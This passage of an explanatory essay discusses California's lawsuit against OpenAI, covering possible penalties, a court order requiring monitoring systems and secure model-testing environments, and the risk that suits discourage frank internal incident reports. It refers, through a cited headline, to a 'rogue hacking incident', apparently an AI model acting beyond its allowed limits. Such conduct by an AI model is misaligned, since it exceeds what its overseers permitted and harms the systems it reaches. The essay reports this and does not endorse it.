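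The suit seeks a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could also count each customer who saw a misleading statement as a violation, which could make the total enormous. The order may matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would force OpenAI to have monitoring systems and secure places to test models. A judge could therefore impose the kind of duty that SB 53 mostly avoids, though neither requirement would change who employs the reviewers.

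The state's use of OpenAI's own incident reports also creates a risk for internal reviewers. A company that keeps frank records of its failures now has reason to worry that those records will appear in a complaint, and its lawyers may encourage staff to write less down. Courts and regulators could reduce this risk by treating companies that conceal incidents much more harshly than those that report them.

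No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed the case. If it proceeds, the state could demand emails, minutes and testimony, including from the Foundation, whose board contains the SSC. This evidence might show who approved the test environment, whether anyone in safety objected, and what the directors knew. Apollo's assessors, who can't read Slack messages, are unlikely to learn as much.
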